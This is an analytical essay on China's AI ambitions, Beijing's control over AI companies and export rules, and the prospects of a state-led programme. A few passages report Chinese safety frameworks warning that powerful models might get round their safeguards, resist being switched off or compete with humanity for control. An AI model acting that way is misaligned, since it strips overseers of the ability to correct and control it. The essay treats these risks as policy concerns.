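State spending fits that explanation. *La strategia cinese per l'IA* (Miele, 2026) puts the national chip fund's three rounds at $20 billion, $29.5 billion and $47.5 billion. The national AI fund, which Beijing set up in early 2025, has $8.2 billion to cover computing power, algorithms, data and applications. In September two ministries published a further five-year plan for electronics, which seeks far more computing power and an overwhelming advantage over foreign rivals in products that include chips (CursDeGuvernare, *Planul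 pe 5 ani al Chinei privind AI și cipurile*). Chips would help with AGI, but also with phones, cars and missiles.

### The people who do want AGI

Company founders are much more open about their aims. ChinaTalk quotes DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng as saying "Our destination is AGI", while Moonshot's Yang Zhilin has called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, has talked about research on superintelligence itself. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, says AGI is his company's ultimate goal. His reason is that wages make up about half of the world's economic output, so a machine that could do most human work would create the largest industry in the world.

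Founders may also overstate their ambitions to impress investors and recruits, and other Chinese executives are less keen on AGI. Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, has said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there. Still, there is little reason to doubt that Liang and Yang mean what they say. Their ambitions matter even if the government doesn't share them, because their companies build the models.

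*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes the most direct claim that China and the United States are in a race to build AGI and that AGI is a goal of China's national government. It cites two groups of state-funded institutes that work on AGI. One centres on the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. The other includes Peking and Tsinghua universities and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose founding director, Zhu Songchun, is a former UCLA professor.

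Both groups are testing their ideas in the city of Wuhan. Their researchers doubt that large models trained on a fixed body of text are enough. They want an AI that learns by interacting with a real or simulated environment and has built-in values that the Communist Party would approve. Zhu's group has built a "large-scale social simulator", in which software agents represent the members of a society of millions. Officials could use it to try out policies and get early warning of trouble. In January 2025 the state's main science foundation included such simulations in its guide for AGI research.

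This shows that the Chinese state pays for research under the name of AGI, and that counting chips isn't enough, since an unusual method might need fewer of them. But it falls well short of showing a race to superintelligence, because Hannas and colleagues write about AGI, not superintelligence, and the uses they describe are industrial efficiency and social control. The project also looks small. The AI computing centre in Wuhan had 400 petaflops in September 2024, less than a five-thousandth of China's total capacity in June 2026.

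### The same facts, read both ways

In early 2025 ChinaTalk staged a debate between two imaginary characters, a believer who thinks China is racing to AGI and a sceptic. They mostly agree about what has happened but disagree about what it means.

| What happened | The believer | The sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition" | He was trying not to alarm the Americans | It fits with Beijing's rules, which held up chatbots for months |
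| Liang Wenfeng met Premier Li Qiang and Xi | The state now backs DeepSeek's ambitions | Hardware companies got the best seats, and Li's next policy report promised wider use of AI, with nothing on AGI |
| The Bank of China promised AI companies 1 trillion yuan over five years | The bank's chairman called large models "a strategic pillar" of national security | The money also covers robots, biotechnology and new materials, and state bankers avoid risky bets |
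| Nobody in China had built a cluster of 100,000 AI chips | Export controls kept the chips out | China added over a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them across small sites |

The row about chips is the most useful because it is the easiest to check. American companies train their best models on clusters of around 100,000 chips or more. At the time, China's industry ministry was funding "AGI" projects that aimed for data centres with 1,024 chips. If the sceptic's figure of a million chips is right, Beijing could have assembled several giant clusters by ordering companies and provinces to pool their chips, but it didn't. The believer can reply that many of those chips were too weak or too varied to work well together. That may be partly true, but it doesn't explain why the ministry's projects aimed for only 1,024.

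ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the better case, especially about the government. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the researcher Kristy Loke reached the same view in The Wire China later in 2025. They found that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods probably wouldn't be enough to reach it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argued that American companies are racing one another to AGI and using China as the excuse.

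### After Mythos

Those judgements predate Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and kept from the public because the model was so good at finding security flaws. The companies given early access to protect their systems included Apple, Google and Microsoft but no Chinese firms, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*. The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* reports that by August, officials in Beijing feared the United States could use such models as weapons and wanted to know why Anthropic denied China access.

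Beijing had also begun to treat its own best models as assets to protect. In July, the Straits Times article *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access and toughening penalties for stealing AI technology. On 13 September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article about the dangers of AI. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chen named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure. He also called AI the main battleground of global technological competition.

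So Beijing does now seem to regard frontier AI as a strategic asset. But that doesn't necessarily mean it believes whoever gets better AI first will rule the world, and Chen's worries were mostly about what enemies could do with AI. Chinese officials have come closest to discussing an intelligence explosion in a safety framework from the internet regulator, quoted in Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). In the 2025 edition, the regulator warned of "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" that could lead AI to compete with humanity for control. It presented these leaps as a danger to prevent and didn't suggest that China should achieve them first.

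Chinese commentary this autumn was mostly sceptical of American attitudes to AI. Miele reports that Global Times, a state newspaper, called a manifesto by the big American AI companies a "Cold War manual" for holding China back. On 5 October China Central Television described public anxiety in America with overtones of "AI doomsday". Ten days later, Mei Yang, writing in the Greater Bay Area Review, accused Washington of turning AI into a project of national strategic competition. The scholar Jiang Yuhao doubted that the technology was worth the money. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarises his argument that huge investment has raised productivity in the tech sector and hardly anywhere else. None of these commentators decides policy, but state television and Global Times would probably sound different if Beijing were preparing the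 public for a race to superintelligence.

### Why it matters who is right

If the Chinese government isn't racing to superintelligence, the US could still provoke the race it fears. Carnegie finds that Chinese leaders tighten control over technology companies when they feel strong and loosen it when they feel behind. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made them feel behind. The Chinese regulator's first draft of rules for such systems required all training data to be true and accurate, which was practically impossible. After companies and scholars objected, the regulator issued a much milder final version. Mythos could have a similar effect on Chinese leaders, and an American Manhattan Project for AGI, which the congressional commission recommended in 2024, would surely have a larger one.

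If Beijing is racing in secret, American restraint would give it time to catch up. While the United States spent its lead on safety work, a Chinese laboratory might close the gap, and Washington might not find out until it was too late to respond. People who fear this may think that coming second would be so bad that even a 5% chance of a secret programme justifies going faster. But going faster also carries a small chance of disaster, because a race makes both countries more likely to lose control of AI, so anyone making this argument has to weigh both risks.

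The most likely possibility seems to be that the Chinese government has no plan to reach superintelligence first, while Chinese companies keep improving their models for profit and prestige. Engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told Mint that they were still behind and that the apocalypse felt like a "first-world problem". An American pause wouldn't stop these companies. Evidence that Beijing isn't racing is therefore a good reason not to panic, but it doesn't show that China would slow down if America did.

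### Signs of a change

Speeches would be weak evidence, since a government racing in secret wouldn't announce it. ChinaTalk suggests watching for a radical concentration of resources together with a new official tone. The concentration matters more because it is expensive and hard to explain any other way. If Beijing took chips from many companies and gave them to one laboratory, or built a few enormous training clusters while hospitals and factories lacked chips, it would be sacrificing AI Plus for something it valued more. Letting companies buy every foreign chip they could get, even though this hurt Chinese chipmakers, would also suggest a race.

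New targets for officials would also be good evidence that the government is trying to reach superintelligence first. A minister whose career depended on reaching a certain level of AI capability by 2028 would behave differently from one who has to get people using smart devices.

Secrecy is harder to interpret, because hiding a powerful model would look like racing, but a government might also do it to keep a hacking tool away from criminals. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three ways Beijing might handle the first Chinese model as capable as Mythos. The developer might publish it, ministries and trusted companies might get it first, or it might stay hidden inside laboratories and government. Tang Jie predicted in June that China would have such a model by the end of the year. Washington has also restricted a model, having had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 taken offline for a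 time.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, with open weights in November, four months after reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access. A government seeking a decisive advantage would be foolish to let its companies give away their best work. But this may only reflect that China is behind, since a follower loses little by publishing what the leader can already do. If Chinese companies caught up and still published everything, it would be hard to believe that their government was trying to reach superintelligence first.

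## How far does Beijing control the companies that build AI?

The Chinese government can stop an AI company from doing almost anything officials know about, but officials may not know much about what happens inside company laboratories. In 2026 Beijing ordered Meta to undo a $2 billion purchase, restricted foreign travel by leading AI staff and drafted export controls on the country's largest models. But its routine checks begin only when a company offers a model to the public. A company that trains a powerful model and keeps it for its own staff faces far fewer rules.

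### Launching a chatbot in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, started out managing online content, and its AI rules still reflect that. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the party came to worry that recommendation algorithms could replace official news with whatever each user liked best. In March 2022 the CAC made companies register these algorithms and give users more control over them. In January 2023 it added rules for deepfakes, including labels and real-name registration.

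The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) later adapted the register for chatbots. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. It must also stop the model from producing content the party forbids. Some of the CAC's earlier demands were too vague to enforce, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy", but technical standards now give developers clearer guidance on how to comply. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified this year, mainly because of labelling requirements and new rules for particular industries.

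Article 2 of the measures exempts companies and universities that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Alibaba could therefore train a model and use it on its own software for a year without registering it.

Companies have also been fairly free to publish model weights abroad. The Bulgarian news site Actualno (2026), in *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, reports that Chinese rules mostly covered online services inside the country, while companies treated weights on foreign platforms as research tools. It cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety tests for only 3.6%, or about 31, of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers. Companies may have tested others privately, but evidently nobody made them publish the results.

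Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) is right that China already has a system for checking AI models before release, at least for launches in China. But the checks come late and mostly concern content, such as whether a chatbot will criticise Xi, so officials learn little from them about whether it could break into a power station.

### Shares, party branches and fear

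The state rarely owns enough of an AI company to control it as a shareholder. In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) studied company constitutions, contracts and official documents for firms including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and Huawei. They found that the state typically holds a minority stake and influences strategy through board seats and preferred shares, while private managers, often the founders, run the business day to day.

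The Communist Party also has branches inside private companies. Its constitution calls for one wherever three or more party members work. In a state-owned company the party committee has a say in major decisions, but in a private company the branch's formal job is to promote party policy and see that the firm obeys the law. Outsiders don't know how much influence these branches have over research at DeepSeek or Moonshot.

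Formal powers like these probably understate the state's influence. Even a government director with 1% of the votes represents a government that can ruin the company. In the crackdown that began in 2020, regulators stopped Ant Group, the payments company linked to Alibaba, from selling shares to the public at the last minute. They fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, investigated the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in America, and destroyed much of the private tutoring industry. Cheng and Lim acknowledge that public documents don't reveal every channel of influence, and a company's constitution would show little sign that it fears punishment.

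### Chips, data centres and money

Beijing also controls companies by supplying things they need. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) quotes an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". Since 2022, a national project called East Data, West Computing has put clusters of data centres in inland regions such as Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, where land and electricity are cheaper. State and private companies compete to use these data centres. This gives officials influence over where companies compute, but it doesn't determine what they train.

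The government also wants Chinese chips in those data centres. Yu describes procurement mandates, tax breaks and informal guidance to state-linked clouds and data centres to move away from Nvidia. This guarantees Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers some customers while their products improve. Private companies have more freedom, though Beijing told them to hold off on buying Nvidia's H200. Because the guidance is informal, officials can easily make exceptions, as they reportedly did for DeepSeek, and outsiders can't easily tell what the rule is.

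Investment funds are a gentler instrument. According to Carnegie, China's central and local governments created an average of 238 new venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and later steered this system towards AI. The funds put money into inland regions that private investors avoided. A start-up that needs the money will locate where officials want it to, but a rich company such as ByteDance has less reason to listen. (Whether all this spending produces good AI is a separate matter.)

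The state is also a major customer. Cheng and Lim found that contracts and regulations tightly limit what companies can do with government data, so companies often use public, synthetic or proprietary data instead. This differs from the common assumption that the state rewards companies with huge amounts of surveillance data.

### How Beijing tightened its grip in 2026

In April the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. The Straits Times reports that officials also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export laws. In June the government tightened its control over foreign deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. These actions gave founders reason to doubt that moving abroad would put them beyond Beijing's reach.

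Officials also began to restrict travel by AI staff. China has long required nuclear scientists and executives at state firms to get permission to travel. In May Bloomberg reported that the government had restricted foreign travel for top AI professionals at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. By September it had told some of them that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). The restrictions aren't a complete ban, and Bloomberg's unnamed sources didn't know whether the approval requirement would apply to every family. But separate rules on exit bans, which took effect on 15 September, cover possible violations of industrial and technological security.

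These restrictions may backfire. Bloomberg points out that ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers, before they are important enough to need permission.

The July talks about foreign access to top Chinese models, led by the Ministry of Commerce, went beyond exports. The options covered open and closed models, including unreleased ones. According to one of Reuters' sources, officials raised the possibility of restricting who could fund AI start-ups and of making leaks of AI technology an offence under the national security law. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a three-level system. Developers would only have to file a notice for basic open-source tools, while more advanced technology would face a security review. The most sensitive models would be kept inside China or not released to the public at all.

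A strange episode came in September, after Anthropic published a 154-page report accusing seven Chinese companies of misusing Claude. Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims* summarises the most serious allegation, that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed their own customers' questions to Claude. Anthropic counted more than 23 million exchanges from Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days. In one case, engineers building a system for a Chinese police bureau had sent DeepSeek data that included national identification numbers. Another case involved surveillance footage from Chengdu, some of it from cameras near military facilities.

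The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that the CAC had opened an investigation. The regulator reportedly summoned all seven companies before concentrating on DeepSeek and Moonshot. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* adds that officials went to both companies' offices to interview executives and staff. But The Standard and Asianet were repeating The Information, which didn't name its sources. The investigation is plausible, but the CAC doesn't appear to have confirmed it or announced a result.

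### The October export rules

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. They would ban exports of six and require licences for the other 17. Beijing has used this list to block a sale before. In 2020, when Trump was threatening to ban TikTok unless an American company bought its US business, the government added algorithms to the list, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

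The bans would cover AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, along with powerful agents used in defence or core government systems. They would also cover models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese law. The rules for large models are broader. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists three tests for the core technology of a model, such as its weights, source code and architecture:

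- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

Meeting any one of these tests is enough to require a licence. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) explains in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* that training a model on "important data", meaning information that could harm national security or the economy if it leaked, is a separate reason for needing a licence. Some news reports implied that a model had to meet this condition in addition to the others.

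Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max already have at least 2 trillion parameters, and Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion. The top-ten test is harder to apply. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute suggests, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, that officials could use public leaderboards such as Arena or Artificial Analysis. But an unreleased model won't be on them. Under all three tests, officials would judge a model by its size, cost and reputation, not by how dangerous it is.

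The same model could face quite different rules depending on how its developer took it abroad:

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through a website, app or other online service | No control |
| Publishes the weights | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Runs the model in its own foreign data centre | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Gives unpublished weights to a foreign customer | Licence |
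| Exports a model trained on "core data" | Ban |

The exemption for online services covers most of what ordinary foreign users do. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already in the public domain would also be exempt. Under the draft, Beijing could therefore stop an open-weight model only before its release.

Colville asks whether the "automatic" licences will be extra paperwork or a new way to control open models. The answer depends largely on how automatic approval is in practice. The state newspaper Global Times, in *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, promises "immediate approval upon filing". But the government would still learn from the filings what was about to leave the country, and a ministry that approved everything at first could later refuse models it objected to.

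Public consultation on the draft ended on 15 November. The government had not adopted it by 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) described it as a proposal.

One part took effect immediately, however. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of any technology on the draft list, including transfers already under way. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list and suggests that Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. Companies must also register when a foreigner takes control of Chinese technology, so officials should learn of a sale like that of Manus before it goes through.

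By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases and foreign licensing, according to a social media account linked to state television and cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The new system also did not stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro the following month.

### The limits of control

Private ownership limits what Beijing can do, though less than it would in America. The bigger difficulty is that dozens of companies compete, so officials have to watch them all, even though they can punish any one of them without crippling the industry. The companies also have some influence over the rules. Baidu and others, for example, quietly lobbied to soften the 2023 measures.

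Local governments have their own aims. Cheng and Lim found that these governments generally attract AI companies with subsidies, tax breaks and grants, and use "selective oversight" to keep the companies in line with national goals. A mayor who has spent years persuading a start-up to move to his city has little reason to inspect it harshly. ChinaTalk notes that even export licensing involves provincial as well as central authorities.

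Central government is divided too. Seven agencies issued the 2023 rules on generative AI. According to Carnegie, the order in which agencies sign affects budgets and careers, and the NDRC used its place just after the CAC to challenge the CAC's dominance. Responsibility was also split in 2026, when the NDRC dealt with Manus, the commerce ministry led the export talks and the CAC reportedly investigated DeepSeek. This could be a sensible division of labour, but it means that no single office obviously has the whole picture of what a company is doing.

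Open weights also limit Beijing's control, because it can punish a developer for publishing a model but can't recall the model. Chinese inspectors have no authority in the foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent chips. The October draft would treat running a restricted model on foreign servers as an export, with easier licensing for companies that use their own data centres. Companies that rent chips don't seem to qualify for the easier licensing. Beijing would still depend largely on companies to report what they were doing abroad, although the threat of an exit ban gives their executives a strong reason to be honest.

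### Three ways to describe the system

Yu calls the Chinese system "managed pluralism". The state decides which industries matter and supplies much of the infrastructure, then lets companies compete. This explains why China has so many good laboratories and why none takes detailed orders from a ministry, but it explains less well why their researchers need permission to go on holiday.

Cheng and Lim describe the state as an investor, regulator and buyer that mostly collaborates with private firms, and they argue that its methods are "not necessarily autocratic". They wrote in 2025, and the travel restrictions and the Manus order have since made that argument harder to accept. But their evidence about daily management still stands, since none of the 2026 measures controls what Liang Wenfeng has DeepSeek research.

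Carnegie's account, in which control tightens when Chinese leaders feel strong, best explains the timing. Since R1, those leaders have been confident about technology but worried about the economy. Carnegie says these two influences had not conflicted since 2017, which made Beijing's next move hard to predict. Confidence seems to have mattered more in 2026, although fear of Mythos clearly played a part too.

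The purpose of control has changed, though. In 2020 the party wanted to curb the power of large companies at home, while in 2026 it has mostly tried to stop people, companies and technology from leaving China. A government can impose such restrictions and still want its laboratories to move as fast as possible, so they are no sign that Beijing wants to slow AI down. They do show that it could force a company to cancel a release or a foreign deal.

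### Can officials see inside a laboratory?

Chinese regulators could almost certainly inspect the country's AI companies if they wanted to, and it is hard to imagine a founder refusing them. The 2023 measures let regulators who inspect a public AI service ask where its training data came from and how the algorithm works. If The Information is right, CAC officials visited two of China's leading AI companies and questioned their executives within weeks of Anthropic's report.

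Officials have a much harder time knowing when to look. If Anthropic's figures are right, DeepSeek was sending almost a million exchanges a day to an American company in July, some of them containing police data. The CAC reportedly acted only after Anthropic made this public in September. It seems unlikely that officials already knew and didn't mind, given how much they care about data security. A large training run would be easier to notice, because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, but officials couldn't tell what the finished model can do by counting chips.

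The October draft would help a little. A company that trained a model on "important data" could avoid that particular licence requirement if the data made up no more than 0.1% of the total and the company met several other conditions. To check whether a company qualified, officials would have to learn what went into the model, but they would learn this only after training, and only if the company wanted to export the model.

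Someone also has to judge whether a model is dangerous, and the government has started work on this. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that authorities were building a safety benchmark to address problems such as data leaks and false answers. In September the national cybersecurity standards committee issued a framework. Actualno reports that it warned for the first time that the most powerful models might get round their safeguards and resist being switched off. In November officials announced plans for safety standards covering development to deployment, according to *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (AiSeek, 2026), but the reports gave no timetable.

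Companies are also writing their own rules. In December DeepSeek published conditions for releasing its most capable models, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports. The business magazine Inc. Russia (2026) explains how they work. DeepSeek will assess each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. If a model matches or beats the best open models in one of these areas but trails the closed ones, DeepSeek's internal ethics committee must approve its release. If it matches the best closed models, DeepSeek will publish the weights only after showing that the safety margin is large enough. Otherwise it may delay the model or limit what it can do.

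This is a serious policy, and it could keep a dangerous model off the internet. But it leaves the decision to DeepSeek, and its main test comes when the company is considering a release. By then DeepSeek's engineers could have been using the model for months. A model that writes code or runs experiments could cause harm before any outsider had used it, whether or not its makers still controlled it.

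To control this earlier stage, Beijing would need to require companies to report large training runs and to let qualified testers examine the models before anyone uses them. The standards announced in November might eventually require both. Until they do, officials will depend mostly on what the companies choose to tell them.

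## Would a state-led Chinese programme be reliable?

If Beijing ran the laboratories itself, it would depend less on what companies chose to tell it. China's record suggests that a state-led programme would be good at building data centres and catching up with American models, but less good at getting ahead of them. The outlook for safety is worse, and a programme can deliver a very capable model on time but still miss a dangerous flaw in it.

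### Bombs, cars and solar panels

The best precedent for a successful state programme is the atomic bomb. China started work on nuclear weapons in 1955 and lost its Soviet advisers in 1960, but it tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967. It launched a satellite in April 1970. In *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), John Lewis and Xue Litai estimate that the nuclear work had cost 10.7 billion yuan by 1964, more than China's defence budgets for 1957 and 1958 combined. The government kept paying for it through a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

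Nuclear weapons suited a state programme unusually well. Other countries had already proved that they worked, the government was the only customer, and a successful test was unmistakable.

Beijing built its electric-car and solar industries differently, by subsidising many companies and letting them compete. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, puts government support for electric cars at about $231 billion between 2009 and 2023. The International Energy Agency reported in 2022 that China had invested more than $50 billion in new solar factories since 2011 and held over 80% of every stage of manufacturing. This approach was very wasteful, and the main Chinese subsidiary of Suntech, once the world's largest maker of solar panels, went bankrupt in 2013. But customers eventually chose between the survivors, and some of the best, such as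 the carmaker BYD, were private.

### Chips, fraud and a secret machine

China's results with chips, which matter most for AI, are more mixed. The national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, has raised about 687 billion yuan since 2014. *China is 'doubling down' on local chip development* (Lim, 2024) describes two successes. The chipmaker SMIC surprised Washington in 2023 with an advanced chip for a Huawei phone, and the memory maker YMTC was on course to challenge its foreign rivals until America blacklisted it in December 2022.

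The fund also ran into corruption. In the summer of 2022, investigators targeted at least six current and former executives of the fund and its management company, including the fund's president, as Caixin Global's *Five Things to Know About China’s Scandal-Struck Chip Industry ‘Big Fund’* (2022) reports. In May 2025 a court gave Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of the chip group Tsinghua Unigroup, a suspended death sentence for embezzlement and other crimes. He had cost state-owned and listed companies more than 1.4 billion yuan by favouring his associates, according to Caixin Global's *Former Tsinghua Unigroup Chairman Zhao Weiguo Receives Suspended Death Sentence* (2025). Unigroup borrowed heavily to expand and defaulted in 2020, but it also founded YMTC, so the money was not all wasted.

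In November 2017, officials in Wuhan announced a chip factory that would create 50,000 jobs. The developer, Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (HSMC), planned to invest 128 billion yuan, according to Caixin Global's *Four Things to Know About China's $18.5 Billion Failed Chip Champ* (2021). It hired one of Taiwan's most famous chip engineers. But ChinaTalk's *Billion Dollar Heist* recounts that HSMC's founders had no background in semiconductors, and some had no college degree. The South China Morning Post found in corporate records that the district government paid in 200 million yuan, while the private owner never paid the 1.8 billion it had promised. HSMC closed in June 2021 without producing any chips for sale.

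The most ambitious project is to build a Chinese version of ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. These machines fire lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second to create EUV light, then focus it with mirrors that take months to make. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret government project in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, had reverse-engineered the company's machines, and Huawei coordinated thousands of other engineers around the country. The prototype produced EUV light but no working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

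There was no sign of working chips by this autumn. Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed in October that China was developing EUV technology, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). That month Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, was also promoting a prototype light source that it promised to commercialise in three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites experts who doubted that China could build a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University, said state-backed projects are under pressure to show results, which gives them a reason to publicise prototypes that are far from useful.

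China has done better with the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026) reports that Aishengna, a state-owned company, began producing them in July and plans to make about five this year and 20 in 2027. Its machines are still far from matching ASML's. According to Stanciuc's *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (2026), China's flagship DUV machine also depends on lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML.

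### Which of these does AI resemble?

So far, China's AI industry has developed most like its electric car industry. The best Chinese models came from competing private companies, and a ministry probably wouldn't have chosen a hedge fund to build R1. The Wire China notes that Beijing passed a law to protect private businesses in April 2025, which doesn't suggest that it planned to take over the laboratories.

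A state-led programme could still work well while China was behind. Like the engineers in Shenzhen, its researchers would know their goal was possible because somebody else had reached it, and they could study the results. Once China passed the frontier, researchers would have nothing to copy and would have to guess which methods would work. An official who picked one method for the whole country could be wrong for years. An AI programme also has no test as conclusive as a nuclear detonation, because a model can get excellent scores and still be poor at the research its makers want it to do.

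If superintelligence needs only much more compute and no new ideas, the bomb becomes a better comparison, and the country that concentrated its resources most ruthlessly might win. But China is short of advanced chips, which its state programmes have found much harder to produce than solar panels. The government can order a company to hand over its chips, but SMIC's machines still limit which chips it can make.

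### How the state spends its money

The government already dominates investment in Chinese start-ups. According to Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, state-owned capital supplied 82% of the new money going into venture funds in 2024, as foreign and private investors withdrew. Over two decades, government funds for favoured industries have attracted commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion). Between 2000 and 2023, nearly a quarter of their capital went to AI-related firms.

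About 80,000 Chinese AI companies have dissolved or deregistered in the past two years. Chinese financiers see this as evidence of a bubble. Leia Wang thinks it is more likely to be industrial policy at work, since Beijing also poured money into solar panels and electric cars faster than those industries could absorb it. That seems right, but it isn't much comfort for a programme in a hurry. (Many of the 80,000 were probably tiny firms that never trained a serious model, so the number doesn't tell us how much the state lost.)

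The state funds are supposed to invest for 15 to 20 years, but national managers usually leave the decisions to regional governments and private investors, who want results sooner. Large sums therefore go to the industries Beijing has chosen but are scattered among regions and companies, which is more likely to produce many competitors than one giant laboratory.

Beijing is trying to make its data centres less scattered with a national computing network that would send AI work to whichever centre has spare capacity. The network is part of a wider infrastructure plan, covered in The Straits Times' *Six Networks*, that one securities firm estimates would cost more than 26 trillion yuan by 2030. *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a $295 billion plan for a national grid of data centres running mostly on Chinese chips.

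China will probably build much of this, because local officials' promotions can depend on how quickly they complete such projects. But that incentive also gives officials less reason to care whether anyone needs the data centres they open, and government researchers have warned of overlapping investment. Distant centres can easily handle users' questions, but they are less suited to training a frontier model, because the chips normally have to exchange data constantly, which is much easier if they are in one place.

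### What would merging the laboratories achieve?

Beijing could go further and combine its best laboratories, as it does in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*. *Red Lines* (2026), an American assessment of the risks from Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models. If all seven had the same number of chips, a merged laboratory would have seven times as many as each has now, which is nearly three doublings. The Institute for Progress's estimate implies that each doubling gains a little over three months, so merging would gain about nine months, more than China's present lag.

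That figure is optimistic. The Institute's estimate compares whole countries, and China would have no more chips in total than before. Companies also need many of their chips to serve customers, and Huawei's chips run different software from Nvidia's. Some of the best chips are in foreign data centres, and the US government would be very unlikely to license an American supplier to rent them to a Chinese government superintelligence project. The US could also respond by pooling its own chips, of which it has far more.

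A merged laboratory would be easier to keep secret. In Shenzhen, project managers gave recruits false identity cards and told them that nobody outside could know they were there. Huawei restricts phone use by staff on its most sensitive chip work and keeps its teams apart. A laboratory run like that would be harder to spy on and wouldn't publish its weights. However, this secrecy could slow research, because AI researchers make progress partly by comparing results. One of Reuters' sources said that teams at Huawei "don't know what the other teams work on".

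The biggest loss under a state-led programme would be the variety of rival approaches. If DeepSeek backs a bad idea today, Moonshot may do better with another. A sensible government could keep some of this rivalry inside a single programme. Asia Times reports that two Chinese teams are working in parallel on light sources for EUV machines. But two AI teams in the same programme would need chips from the same committee, and the one with better political connections might get them.

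Staff would be a problem too. Founders such as Liang Wenfeng and Yang Zhilin have their own companies to run and might not want to work for each other. Huawei's chip engineers often sleep at work and can't go home during the week. Beijing could pay AI researchers well and stop them from leaving the country, but it can't force them to have good ideas. The most talented students might choose another field.

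Merging would also take time. Google combined its two AI laboratories in April 2023 and released its first Gemini model that December, but it already owned both. Aishengna started production after absorbing teams from two Chinese lithography companies, but the merger may have contributed little, because one of those teams had begun testing a machine the year before. A merger would make most sense if Chinese leaders believed that the decisive breakthrough was months away and that they already knew how to reach it. If they were wrong about either, they would have given up a varied industry for a temporary increase in chips.

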